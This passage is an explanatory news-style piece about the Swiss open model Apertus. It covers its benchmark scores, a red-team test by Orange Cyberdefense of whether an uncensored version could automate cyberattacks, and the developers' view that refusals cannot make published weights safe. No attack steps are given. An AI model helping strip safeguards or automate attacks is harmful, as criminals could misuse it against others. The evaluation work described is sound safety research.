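The hand tests are believable mainly because Apertus isn't a very strong model. On GPQA, a difficult science exam with four options per question, the 70B model scored 32.1 percent, not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing. Llama 3.3 70B scored 58.5 percent, and the much smaller Gemma 4 31B scored 72.1 percent. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says that Apertus isn't meant to compete with the most advanced private models. *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that people downloaded Apertus more than four million times in its first year, but that weaknesses on key tasks made it less competitive.

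The same tests would probably turn out differently on a leading open-weight model, at least for hacking. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro can carry out much of a cyberattack, so their developers couldn't argue that an uncensored version would be useless to a criminal.

Orange Cyberdefense found that Apertus was too unreliable at producing output in a fixed format to automate attacks, but this weakness may not last. In a test of single requests to use a software tool, the 70B model scored 70.1 percent, up from 58.0 for its predecessor and close to Llama 3.3's 71.6. Apertus can't yet combine tools with extended reasoning, and the developers list this as one of their first priorities to fix.

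The improvement would also help defenders. *Switzerland's open AI model could help guard the web* (Ibrahim, 2026) notes that open models like Apertus could help protect against faster and more autonomous cyberattacks, but that criminals could exploit the same abilities. A model too weak to help attackers much would probably also be of little use for finding flaws before they do.

The developers plan to release increasingly capable models regularly, so they will have to repeat the tests each time. By their own reasoning, if an uncensored version ever gives useful help with a weapon, stronger refusals won't make the model safe to publish. They would have to remove the knowledge from the model or keep the weights private.
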